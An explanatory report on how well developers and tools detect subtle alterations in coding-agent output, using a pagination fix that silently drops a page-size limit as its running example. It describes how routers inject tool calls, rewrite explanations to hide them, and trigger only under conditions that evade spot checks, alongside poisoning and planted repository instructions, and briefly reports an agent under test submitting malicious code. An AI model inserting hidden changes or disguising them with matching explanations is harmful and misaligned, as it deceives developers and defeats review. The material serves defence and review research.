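# How well developers and tools detect subtle alterations in agent-written code

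## What a developer reviews when an agent writes the code

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. For decades the author was another developer, but now it is often a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading a repository (the folder with a project's files and their history), editing files and running commands until it completes a task that a developer described in ordinary language. The developer then receives the changed files and a written account of the changes, and decides whether to accept them.

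The code and the agent's account of it may each differ from what the model would have produced without interference. Someone can change a command on its way from the model to the developer's machine, or influence the model to write something the developer never asked for. They can then use a language model to reword the account to fit the changed code. Whether a reviewer notices depends a good deal on what the reviewer sees, which depends on how the agent works.

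### One turn of a coding agent

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how far coding agents have spread on GitHub, defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools and works toward a given goal. An ordinary program around the model, which developers call the harness, runs the loop. The harness can be very short. The research agent in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) has a harness of 18 lines of code.

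1. The harness sends the model a request, which contains the developer's task, standing instructions, a list of available tools and the history of the session so far.
2. The model returns a response.
3. If the response contains a tool call, meaning a structured instruction to run a particular command or change a particular file, the harness executes it.
4. The harness adds the result (the output of a test run, say) to the history and sends the next request.

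A response without a tool call ends the loop, and the harness presents its text as the final answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the loop this way, as does Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) for Codex. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the developer's message and the agent's final one, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Fu, Li and colleagues, in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), use "turn" for a single request and response. This narrower sense is better for discussing review, since one bad response among hundreds is enough to do damage.

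They also split the response into two parts, r = ⟨text, action⟩. The text is the explanation the developer reads, and the action is the tool call, including the choice of tool, its arguments and the order of calls. The harness executes the tool call whether or not the explanation describes it, and the format doesn't require the two to match. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code on the developer's disk, and the closing message only reports on it.

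### A pagination fix with one line too many

Suppose a web service lists a shop's orders in pages. Each request specifies a page number and a page size, and the server returns at most 100 orders at once. An arithmetic bug makes the last order on each page reappear at the top of the next, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent corrects the faulty line and runs the tests, which pass.

But the change also edits a second line, removing the code that capped the requested page size at 100. The repeated order is gone, but a single request can now pull every order in the database, which could stall the server or help someone copy the data in bulk. Tests that only check for repeated orders will pass with or without the cap.

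The same code change could be described as "Fix repeated order at page boundaries" or as "Fix repeated order at page boundaries; simplify parameter handling". A careful reader of the first description can find a changed line that it doesn't explain. The second description does offer an explanation for that line, and it is loosely true because the new line is simpler, but it still doesn't mention the limit, which is the only thing about the line that matters.

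### What makes a change an alteration

An alteration is a change to the agent's output that was caused by a third party's interference and that neither the developer nor the model's provider intended. In a polished alteration, a language model has also rewritten the explanation to match the change. Fu and colleagues distinguish four levels of interference by subtlety, the least subtle being a bare replacement of the response.

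An honest bug involves no such interference. An agent that rewrites the whole function to fix the arithmetic may accidentally drop the limit. A model can also produce bad code less innocently, for example by weakening a test so that it passes, but nobody has tampered with that output either. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an honest provider and an honest model, and excludes the case of a model that emits a malicious tool call on its own. The definition by intention is a little wider than the paper's because it also covers a model that an outsider has corrupted or misled.

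The pagination diff shows none of this. It looks the same whether a careless mistake or an attacker removed the limit, and a reviewer can object to the line without knowing which. The distinction matters more for the explanation, because someone who writes an honest bug usually doesn't know about it and so is unlikely to include a cover story. It also affects what happens after the bug is found, since a deliberate alteration calls for finding out how it got in and what else came in the same way.

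Alterations can arise in at least three ways, all covered by the US standards institute NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which the OECD summarizes. First, an intermediary can change the response in transit. Many developers connect their agents through an API router, a service that forwards requests and responses between the agent and the model provider and can read both. Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 28 paid and 400 free routers in *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) and found that 1 paid and 8 free ones injected malicious code. Second, an attacker can poison the training data so that the model learns to misbehave. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with dataset size. Third, someone can plant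 instructions in the files that the agent reads. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats the developer's request as trusted and everything from the repository or command output as untrusted, including configuration files that any contributor can edit, but the model reads all of it as one text.

Whether a clean original exists depends on which of these routes the alteration took. If a router changed the response, the original is what the provider sent, and in principle someone could compare the two. The agent can't do this unaided because, as Xie and colleagues explain, it can't tell from outside whether the router returned the provider's response or a substitute. With poisoned training data or planted instructions, the model itself produced the harmful output, so there is no clean copy. A reviewer can only compare the code with the developer's request and use their own judgement.

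### The approval prompt

A developer can review an agent's work at the approval prompt, in the diff, and in the pull request. Only the approval prompt comes before the action. Before executing a tool call, the harness shows the developer a single pending command or edit and asks whether to proceed. The developer can refuse it, but has to judge it without seeing the later steps, and a line that looks odd alone may make sense three edits later.

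Permission prompts also cover only some of an agent's actions. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes permissions that developers can set for each tool, from always allowed through case-by-case approval to forbidden, and says that permissive settings let developers get on with other work. Vendors' defaults also tend to be permissive. According to *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a Manual mode asks before most edits and shell commands, but current versions normally start interactive sessions in an auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the developer. In auto mode, edits to files in the working directory go ahead without a prompt or a check by the second model, except on certain protected paths.

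The pagination edit is of this kind, and Codex would treat it the same way under its usual preset for folders under version control. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex then edits files and runs commands inside the workspace automatically, and asks only about edits outside it or commands that need the network. Developers can have a reviewer agent decide those requests, but it judges only the actions that would have needed approval anyway. In both products, then, the edit with the missing limit would normally be saved to disk before anyone could object. This design is defensible for stopping an agent from deleting a database or sending out a password, but it does little about a harmful line in an ordinary source file.

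Some developers turn off approval prompts. Liu and colleagues set up weakly configured decoy relays to see who would use them, and counted 401 sessions already running in the fully autonomous "YOLO" mode, which OpenAI's documentation defines as no sandbox and no approvals. People who send their traffic through an unknown relay are probably less cautious than most, so the figure is weak evidence about developers in general.

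### The diff

The diff is the list of lines that a change adds and removes, and developers commonly read it at the end of a session. Anthropic offers a mode for people who prefer this to approving each edit as it comes. A big advantage of the diff is that it shows the old and new versions of both edited lines in the pagination fix, whatever the description says about them. But it doesn't show the reason for the old line. Unless a comment records why the page size was set to 100, the reviewer has to know or guess that it protected the server.

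A diff also shows only changes to files. If the agent ran a command that sent data elsewhere or installed a package on the developer's machine, the diff won't show it unless a file in the repository changed. A plain `git diff` even omits new files that the developer has not yet added to version control. Diffs could therefore miss many harmful actions. Of the 400 malicious tool calls that Fu and colleagues wrote for their experiments, 277 were shell commands, 74 created files and 49 edited existing ones. The researchers chose that mix, so it is not an estimate of what real attackers do, but it shows how much of the possible harm lies in commands, which a diff reveals only through the files they change.

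The session log shows some of what a diff leaves out. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a text file on the developer's machine. In the guide's example of fixing failing tests, the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits the code and runs the tests again. A diff would show only the edit. The log includes every step, but it is much longer. It also records responses as they reached the agent, so if a router changed a response on the way, the log contains the changed version rather than the original.

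### The pull request

A pull request is a proposed change, with a title and a description, that its author submits for review before anyone merges it into the main version of the program. The reviewer is often a colleague who took no part in the session, but who can compare the diff with the description of what it does. In the version of the pagination fix that omits the limit, this comparison is the best chance of catching the omission.

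The colleague usually does not see the commands that ran in the session or the prompts that the developer approved, and often does not see the original request either. Not seeing the request matters in the polished version. The developer who wrote "fix the repeated order" can wonder why the parameter handling was simplified, but a colleague who has only the description will more likely assume that the simplification was part of the job.

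The pull request description is not independent of the code, either. When the agent opens the pull request itself, it sends the description to the harness in a tool call, and whoever can change one tool call can probably change another. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can open a pull request that matches the developer's request without a permission prompt, though Anthropic says that the reviewing model by default blocks the agent from merging one that no human has approved. A person may therefore first see the change in the pull request, and in some workflows, where agents run with little or no supervision, much of the code goes unread even there.

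### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

Judging how well detection works requires counting correct flags and false alarms separately. For example, a reviewer might read 110 diffs, 10 with an alteration and 100 sound, and flag 6 of the altered diffs and 5 of the sound ones.

The hit rate is the share of altered or flawed changes that the reviewer flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags, here 5 of 100, or 5%. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. The base rate, which does not depend on the reviewer's skill, is the share of all changes that are altered or flawed, here 10 of 110, or about 9%.

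The�base rate, meaning the share of diffs that have been altered, affects how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose a reviewer checks 10 altered diffs and 100 sound ones, and raises 11 flags, 6 of them correct. If the same 10 altered diffs were among 10,000 sound ones, a reviewer with the same hit and false-alarm rates would still catch 6 but would also raise 500 false alarms, so only about 1 flag in 100 would be correct. In general, with hit rate h, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of flags that are correct is hb / (hb + f(1 − b)). When b is very small, even a modest f makes most flags false alarms.

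It is hard to estimate how often agent-written changes are altered outside experiments. Liu and colleagues found that 9 of 428 routers, about 2%, were malicious, but the share of altered changes depends on how many developers use those routers and how often each router interferes. In addition, 2 of the routers in the study had triggers designed to evade detection.

Published trials also use other names, which don't always refer to these same quantities. The "defense success rate" of Fu and colleagues is a hit rate, the share of malicious tool calls that a safeguard denies before execution. Their "wrong-block ratio" is the number of harmless calls blocked divided by all blocked calls, rather than by all harmless calls as in a false-alarm rate. For the reviewer with 110 diffs, the equivalent ratio would be 5 of 11, or 45%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

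## How a response can be altered and which clues remain

The clues available to a reviewer depend on how much of the agent's response someone has rewritten. Fu and colleagues, who were considering API routers, sort each altered response into one of four levels, from L1, the crudest, to L4, the subtlest. A poisoned or misled model writes the altered response itself, including the explanation, so its output would probably look most like L4.

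### The four levels in the pagination fix

In the pagination example, the agent is about to correct the line that makes the last order on a page reappear on the next.

At L1 the developer sees an action with no explanation. A single edit, which removes the limit of 100 orders per page, replaces the provider's response. The faulty line is untouched, so the order still repeats. The agent will probably fix that line a turn or two later, and by then the removed limit will be one edit among several in the diff.

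An L2 response contains everything the model wrote, plus one more action. In the text, the agent announces a correction at the page boundary, and makes it. A second edit then removes the limit, with no explanation in the text.

At L3 the edits are the same, but the text now describes them as a correction at the page boundary and some simpler parameter handling. The developer therefore finds the same number of edits in the code as the text mentions, which is two.

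At L4, the whole response is new, so there is no boundary between original and added text for a reader to find. In the pagination fix, the response might present page boundaries and page sizes as two parts of one repair. L3 and L4 both count as polished alterations, and a developer who sees only the finished response may be unable to tell them apart.

### Clues at each level

| Clue | L1: replaced, no explanation | L2: extra action | L3: explanation rewritten to match | L4: regenerated whole |
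|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing text | Survives | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Unexplained action | Survives | Survives | Gone | Gone |
| Break in style | In the action only | Between the genuine response and the added action | Weaker | Weaker, with no edit boundary |
| Action outside the task | Depends on the action | Depends on the action | Depends on the action | Depends on the action |
| Changed test result | Possible, since a genuine step is lost | Depends on the action | Depends on the action | Depends on the action |

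The entries for missing text and unexplained actions follow from how Fu and colleagues define the levels. In practice, missing text is a weak clue even at L1, because genuine responses can lack text. For example, the researchers reproduce one provider response, in abridged form, that contains only a tool call. A developer who stopped at every action without text would probably stop at many genuine ones.

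There is a little evidence on how much of a break in style survives polishing at L4. Fu and colleagues had a language model rate L4 responses on a scale from 1 to 5. In the setting they used for their trials, 12 ratings averaged about 2.2 for naturalness and 1.8 for how well the response continued the session so far. These scores are low for responses that are supposed to show no break in style. But the ratings cover only altered responses, so it's hard to know how a genuine one would have scored, and 12 ratings by one model is a small sample.

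An action outside the task can be easy to recognize if someone looks. In one of the researchers' runs, the agent was fixing a false warning in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database queries for style. It read the relevant rule and its tests, then on the fourth turn ran an unrelated command that downloaded a script from the internet and executed it. The command ran without review, and the rest of the session still looked like plausible debugging.

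Test results are the least dependable of the five clues. Fu and colleagues compared task success with and without an alteration only at L1, where the genuine step disappears. Even there, success fell by just 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made agents' solutions to programming problems less secure, and the share that passed the public tests dropped only from 65.4% to 62.4%. A developer watching one session cannot see a three-point drop in an average. Failed tests are also common in coding sessions and usually have an innocent cause.

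### The argument from consistency

Polishing is supposed to make alterations harder to detect because of the way people review. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Reviewers rely on the explanation to decide what a change does and which parts need a closer look.
2. If the explanation and the action don't match, the mismatch alerts them.
3. Polishing removes the mismatch.
4. So the only thing left to check is how the code relates to the task.

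Reviewers plausibly rely on the explanation, since few people have time to work out every line from scratch. Luo and colleagues similarly assume that developers commonly judge an agent's actions by the evidence it reports, such as test results and transcripts. But reviewers surely differ, and a polished description is much less likely to mislead someone who reads the diff before the description.

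Whether a mismatch alerts people has to be tested separately, and studies of pull requests with mismatched descriptions are partly relevant. A reviewer could easily see an unexplained edit and assume it was tidying. If so, polishing makes less difference to detection, because the L2 version was already passing review.

Polishing removes the mismatch almost by definition, but in practice it may not remove all of it. The model that rated L4 responses for Fu and colleagues gave them an average of 3.75 out of 5 for how naturally the text introduced the action. This was the highest of its four marks, so the rewriting did best at matching the text to the action, but a careful reader could still find something off.

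The conclusion is too strong. A developer who remembers why the page size had a limit would object to its removal in all four versions, without consulting the explanation or the request. A test that tries to fetch 10,000 orders at once would also fail in all four. The argument does establish that a reviewer can't catch a well-polished alteration just by comparing one part of the response with another. They need something from outside the response, such as the original request, their own knowledge of the program, or a tool that ignores the explanation.

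The argument also applies only to reviewers who use the explanation. Fu and colleagues tested four AI reviewers instructed to judge an action by its full effect, and the reviewers' hit rates changed by only −6.5 to +2.5 percentage points between L2 and L3.

### Does a matching explanation give the alteration away?

However, polishing might help the reviewer. At L2, the removed limit appears only in the diff, where a tired reader can miss it. The L3 text mentions parameter handling, so a reader can ask what that has to do with a repeated order.

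One of the L4 responses that Fu and colleagues reproduce supports the objection. The task was to fix a function that went wrong when one of its inputs was zero. The altered text stated that the agent would install some packages from an internal registry and then search for the function. A developer who wonders why a division problem requires new packages has more or less found the alteration. The ratings also support the objection, with an average of only 2.0 out of 5 for relevance to the task.

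The objection holds when the action is foreign to the task and the text mentions it plainly. It is weaker when the text is as vague as "simplify parameter handling". Fu and colleagues' collection of altered actions includes a file cache with a timing flaw. The accompanying text says that the code avoids overwriting existing entries, which is a fair description of its purpose, but a reader could agree with it and still miss the flaw.

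The objection also fails when the alteration lies inside the requested work. Suppose the developer had asked the agent to let customers choose how many orders they see on a page. That task requires a change to the page-size code, so a reviewer who asks only whether the change was needed would find nothing wrong. The reviewer would have to ask whether the task required removing the page-size limit, and answering that takes some understanding of why the limit was there.

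Luo and colleagues studied this kind of case, in which the weakness is part of the fix that the developer asked for. They list the public tests, the diff and the execution record as looking the same in clean and altered runs. The diff does show the altered lines, though, and a reader who knows the relevant kind of vulnerability could recognize them. Because nothing about the change looks out of place, the reader has to notice that the code itself is unsafe.

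### A limit on what one clue can detect

The argument also has a formal version, which covers any clue and any way of using it. Treat a clue as something that a reviewer observes about a response, such as the number of edits that the text doesn't explain. Let P be the distribution of this observation among altered responses and Q its distribution among genuine ones. The reviewer flags a response when the observation falls in some set A, for example "one or more unexplained edits". The hit rate is then h = P(A), the false-alarm rate is f = Q(A), and

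h − f = P(A) − Q(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

TV(P, Q), the total variation distance between the two distributions, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the clue has the same distribution in altered and genuine responses, and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. The inequality holds because the difference for A, the set of outcomes the reviewer flags, can't exceed the largest difference over all sets. It still holds if the reviewer flags some borderline cases at random, since this only averages over several choices of A.

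A reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 5% therefore catches at most 15% of altered responses when the distance is 0.1. Polishing could reduce the hit rate to this level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader notices an unexplained edit in 5% of genuine responses and 55% of altered ones, and flags exactly those responses. The hit rate is 55%, and the distance for this clue is 0.5. If polishing the altered responses lowers the 55% to 15%, the hit rate falls to 15% and the distance to 0.1.

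Becoming more suspicious doesn't help much, because at a distance of 0.1, a reader would have to flag at least 40% of the genuine responses to catch half of the altered ones.

The bound applies to one clue at a time, and a combination of clues can be more informative than any of them alone. At L2, the text looks ordinary because it is genuine, and the added edit may look ordinary too, so that only the pair is unusual. Applying the bound to consistency therefore requires treating the text and the edit as a single observation, which polishing makes less informative.

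Relevance to the task is judged by comparing the code with the developer's request, and rewording the explanation changes neither. Polishing the explanation therefore brings altered responses closer to unaltered ones in style and consistency, but not necessarily in relevance. The difference in relevance can still be small, because whoever makes the alteration may choose one that fits the task, such as removing a limit when the request is about page sizes. Honest agents also make edits that nobody asked for, so an irrelevant edit is weaker evidence of alteration.

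Luo and colleagues applied a statistical test of whether samples of a model's responses come from the same distribution. Set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flagged 54.2% of the polished runs. If the false-alarm rate really was 5%, the distance after polishing, for whatever the test detected, must have been at least 0.49, far above 0.1. That result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that polished responses are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. However, small differences add up over the samples the test uses, so a person reading a single explanation has much less evidence to work with.

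### Altering routers and spot checks

How often reviewers encounter altered responses depends partly on how common altering routers are. In the best-known count, Liu and colleagues found 9 altering routers among the 428 they tested. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes their method. They connected a coding agent to each router and gave it tasks that involved running commands, installing packages and handling files. They executed every returned tool call in an isolated environment and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as altering only if it changed a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or dependency.

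This strict definition makes the 9 cases fairly convincing, but it would have missed the pagination edit, which runs no command and installs nothing. The count is therefore better read as a minimum for the routers tested. It is also hard to generalize to other routers, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the researchers left out company-run and invitation-only services.

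Two of the nine routers, both free, altered responses only under certain conditions. One did so only after the first 50 requests. The other did so only in sessions that appeared to run without approval prompts, and only if the project was written in Rust or Go. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) points out that such a router can behave normally during short tests. Liu and colleagues caution that some routers may have had further conditions that their tests never met.

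Testing a router before trusting it may not reveal that it alters responses. A developer who sends 20 requests and inspects each response without error will find nothing wrong with the router that waits for 50 requests, because it hasn't altered anything yet. Sending 200 requests would expose that router, but if the test project is in Python, no number of requests would expose the other one.

Rare alterations are easy to miss even without such conditions. If a router alters 1 response in 100 at random, 20 requests have about an 18% chance of including an altered one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 requests. The chance of detecting an alteration is lower, because reviewers probably won't always recognize a polished altered response on sight.

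In a more recent study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found no routers that altered responses. They tested 20 services offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 by sending harmless requests for code and setup instructions and screening the responses for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. Over two rounds, the screening flagged 91 of 3,332 responses, and the researchers judged all 91 benign after reading them in context. If the responses were independent, the rate of confirmable injections in this kind of traffic would be below 0.09%, with 95% confidence.

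The problem may still exist. At the rate Liu and colleagues found, about two-thirds of random samples of 20 routers would contain none that alter responses. Wu and colleagues also sampled a different part of the market, English-language sites that accept credit cards or PayPal, and they warn against pooling their rates with those of other studies. They sent standalone requests with no long history, no secrets and no executed tool calls, so they might have missed a router that alters responses only in long or unattended sessions.

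Their repeat measurements suggest another weakness of spot checks, which is that the result can depend on the date. In the first round, four of the services returned tool calls even though tools were switched off in the requests. In the second round, 11 to 18 days later, none did. The calls were for a harmless placeholder tool, and the cause may have been the model or a faulty format conversion rather than tampering. The path can also be longer than it looks, because routers often forward requests to other routers and the developer chooses only the first.

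A spot check is therefore useful mainly for exposing a router that alters responses freely. Checking a random sample of responses from real sessions is better, because those sessions meet whatever conditions for alteration the developer's own work would meet. But the reviewer still has to recognize an alteration from the clues that remain, and by then the agent may already have acted on it. Signatures from the model provider would avoid the sampling problem, because the agent's software could check every response before acting on it.

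## Reading the code and how often reviewers find planted flaws

Spot checks and ordinary reviews both depend on a person recognizing a harmful line while reading it. Researchers measure how often people do this by planting a flaw in a small code change and asking developers to review it. Each participant usually reads one change, so the hit rate is the share of participants who point out the flaw. The researchers read the comments and count only those that identify the actual defect, not vague complaints.

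### Missing knowledge or missing attention

Developers might miss a security flaw because they can't recognize it, or because they aren't looking for one. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations. They recruited 146 participants online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. The participants reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations. They knew that the research was about code review, but not that it was about security.

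For 80 participants, the change contained an SQL injection flaw, in which the program puts a user's text directly into a database command, so the user can change what the command does. For the other 66, the program accepted a whole number from the user without checking that it was within limits, so the user could benefit by entering a negative number. Both flaws occur because the program uses input without checking it properly, but SQL injection is a textbook attack and the unchecked quantity has no famous example.

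Fifty-two of the 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked quantity. The paper describes the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the ratio of the odds, where the odds are the number of people who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it. The share of participants who found the SQL injection was about three times as high.

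The unchecked quantity closely resembles the flaw in the pagination example, where the server accepts any page size. So 21% is a reasonable first guess at how often a reviewer with no particular interest in security would object to the missing limit. The pagination flaw may be easier to catch, since the diff shows the old limit being deleted, whereas the vacation code never had one. It may also be harder to catch, since the change can come with text that makes the deletion seem justified.

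After the first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, and of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity, 7 did. These 20 people evidently had the knowledge but hadn't applied it. Most of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security or had been looking for other kinds of defects.

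The remaining 60 never found the flaw, and 45 of them were reviewing the code with the unchecked quantity. Those who missed the SQL injection twice mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. Those who missed the unchecked quantity cited lack of attention 10 times, a focus on other aspects of the code 9 times, and lack of knowledge only 6 times. Another 8 answers came from people who had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same change for the vulnerability. A general warning seems to be enough for people to find a famous flaw they know, but with an obscure one they still don't know where to look.

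Developers who said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code, and those who reviewed code often, did better in the first review. Years of professional experience had no significant effect.

The sorting into knowledge and attention isn't perfect, because people gave their reasons after seeing the answer. The experiment also had no group that read the code twice without a warning, so the second look may have helped by itself. The ordinary bug is some evidence against this, since 76 participants found it in the first review and nobody found it in the second. However, participants were looking for a vulnerability by then, so the result could also mean that focusing on security makes reviewers less likely to notice other problems.

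### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

A year later, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) compared separate groups, which avoids the problem of the second look. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registers users on a website. The code had two planted flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

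One group received no special instructions. The researchers told the other three that they were interested in security issues, and gave two of those groups a checklist. The general checklist had 22 questions, and the tailored one had only the seven relevant to this change.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
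| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking for security tripled the probability of finding at least one of the two flaws, from 24% (8 of the 33 uninstructed participants) to 72% (84 of the 117 in the other groups). The paper's headline result is that asking makes detection eight times as likely, but that figure is also an odds ratio, and it matches the one these counts give.

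That is still a large effect for one sentence of instruction. The 3% for the logged password comes from a single person, who worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, but even then the instruction would have nearly tripled it.

Asking participants to look for security problems helped those who weren't thinking about security more than those who lacked the knowledge to recognize a flaw. Uninstructed participants who missed the logged password most often explained that they had been concentrating on something other than security. Those who missed the use of MD5 most often said they didn't know enough, and this remained the main explanation among participants who had been asked to look for security problems.

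This may also be why the checklists added so little. Both checklists covered the planted flaws, and the software warned participants about unanswered questions. But a reader who follows a checklist to the password code still has to know which algorithms are weak. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 said it had helped, though ten said they could have found the flaws without it.

The groups were small, so I wouldn't conclude from this that checklists are useless. For MD5, the difference between the tailored checklist and the plain instruction was 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −13 to +28, so a moderate benefit is still possible. But the plain instruction takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to start with it.

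Reviewers apparently don't set out to look for security problems unless told to. In a survey by Braz and Bacchelli (2022), only 9 respondents mentioned security when asked what they focus on in a review. Once the survey brought up security, 111 said they always consider it. The experiments suggest that the unprompted answers are closer to what reviewers do.

Neither experiment measured the false-alarm rate for sound changes, because every participant received a flawed one. A reviewer who is looking for vulnerabilities may well object to more harmless code, and the results don't show how many such objections a team would face.

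### Longer reviews and shorter excerpts

Even reviewers hired to look for vulnerabilities miss some. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues paid 30 developers to review a web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types. None of the developers found all seven.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because it is compatible with hit rates like those of the instructed groups in the 2022 experiment. A reviewer with a 60% chance of catching each vulnerability, independently of the others, would find all seven less than 3% of the time. There is about a 43% chance that none of 30 such reviewers would find all seven. Still, finding one or two problems in a long agent session is no reason to think the rest is clean.

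Giving reviewers less to read might help. Program slicing reduces a program to the statements relevant to a chosen value or line. *On the Effects of Program Slicing for Vulnerability Detection during Code Inspection* (2024) describes an experiment in which 236 master's students in security courses looked for vulnerable lines in files from Apache Tomcat, a widely used web server. Some students had the original file and others had a slice of it. Those given a slice were more likely to find something rather than nothing, but among students who found some correct lines, results were equivalent for the two versions. Papotti, Tuma and Massacci (2025) published the full study under the same title.

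So slicing seems to help people get started, but in real reviews someone also has to decide which value to follow. In the pagination fix, choosing to slice on the page size is a large part of finding the missing limit, which is hard to overlook once the screen shows only the code involving the page size.

### The order of the files

Review tools such as GitHub list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 participants to review five short Java files, with one ordinary bug in the first file and another in the last. For about half the participants, those two files were swapped.

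One bug denied a discount to customers who were entitled to it. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The paper reports this as 64% lower odds, which corresponds to a detection rate about 41% lower. For the other bug, a missing statement that made the program apply the wrong shipping cost, the rates were 52% when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance.

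Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, which may explain the difference. Yet nearly three-quarters said the position of the discount bug had made no difference to whether they found it.

Neither bug was a security flaw, and the review was small, with five files of about 50 lines. A larger recent study gives weaker evidence about real projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects and checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. The next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth. The correlation between position and later bug fixes was only 0.02.

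That comparison doesn't replicate the experiment, and it can't show that the order of the files caused the bugs. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the effect of a file's position is mixed with the effect of the size of the change. A later bug fix is also only a rough sign that a reviewer missed something, because the bug may have come from elsewhere.

Each additional file in a pull request lowered by 8.7% the odds that any given file received a comment, which matters for agent-written code because agents can change many files at once. Files with comments were slightly more likely to need a bug fix later. Reviewers probably comment more on difficult files, so this doesn't mean that comments do harm, but a pull request with many comments hasn't necessarily been read closely.

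### What the experiments leave out

All these planted flaws were ordinary mistakes with no written justification. Nobody told participants in the 2022 security experiment, for example, that MD5 was there for compatibility with older accounts. A polished alteration comes with such an explanation, which may satisfy reviewers who would otherwise have questioned the code. If we consider only the effect of this text, the measured hit rates are more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often reviewers would catch polished alterations.

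Other differences have the opposite effect. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, unlike a developer who maintains the program. The experiments also used short, self-contained changes that showed everything a reader needed to spot the flaw. Altered changes are presumably much rarer at work than planted flaws are in experiments, and people may read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it.

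I treat these numbers as a rough guide. Reviewers with no reason to think about security found less familiar flaws between 3% and 21% of the time. Those who had a reason found them about half the time, and found flaws they already knew more often.

### A reading procedure

The results support a fairly simple way to read a code change. Its parts come from separate experiments, so how well they work together is partly a matter of judgment.

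1. **State the security question before opening the diff.** "Is this secure?" is probably too vague, given how little the general warning helped with the unchecked quantity. A better question is what someone outside the team can do after this change that they couldn't do before.
2. **Open the riskiest files first.** These are the files that receive data from outside, handle passwords or permissions, or build database commands. The order on the screen doesn't matter, and a reviewer who is going to get tired should get tired in the documentation.
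3. **Trace each input to its use, in the old version and the new one.** Follow every value that an outsider can set, and note each check it passes on the way. A check that appears only in the old version needs a reason.
4. **Look up whatever seems to be taken care of elsewhere.** One participant in the 2022 experiment missed MD5 after assuming that another part of the software could configure the algorithm. If a check has moved, the reviewer should be able to find it.

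For the pagination fix, the security question becomes how much data a single request can now retrieve. Suppose the pull request contains a changelog, the handler for order requests, and a test file. The reviewer opens the handler first, even though an alphabetical list might well put the changelog at the top.

Outsiders can set two values there, the page number and the page size. The page number goes into the corrected arithmetic and then into the database query, as before. The old code capped the page size at 100, but the new version passes it straight into the query. The reviewer finds the missing limit without using the description, so it doesn't matter whether the description mentions "parameter handling".

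The fourth step is to open any other component that the reviewer assumes limits the size of requests and check that it does. If it has no limit either, the reviewer can reject the change.

Tracing works well here because the flaw lies on the path of an input. It would also lead a reader to the MD5 call, but the reader would have to know already that MD5 is weak. Tracing doesn't help with anything that isn't in the diff.

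### Two cases outside the laboratory

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the maintainer of an open-source project had rejected malicious code from an agent under test. Human review can therefore stop such code before it is merged. But one rejection isn't enough to estimate how often maintainers catch malicious code, because that would also require counting the malicious contributions they accepted. Maintainers also reject contributions for reasons unrelated to security, such as not wanting the feature, and a rejection of that kind protects the project only by chance.

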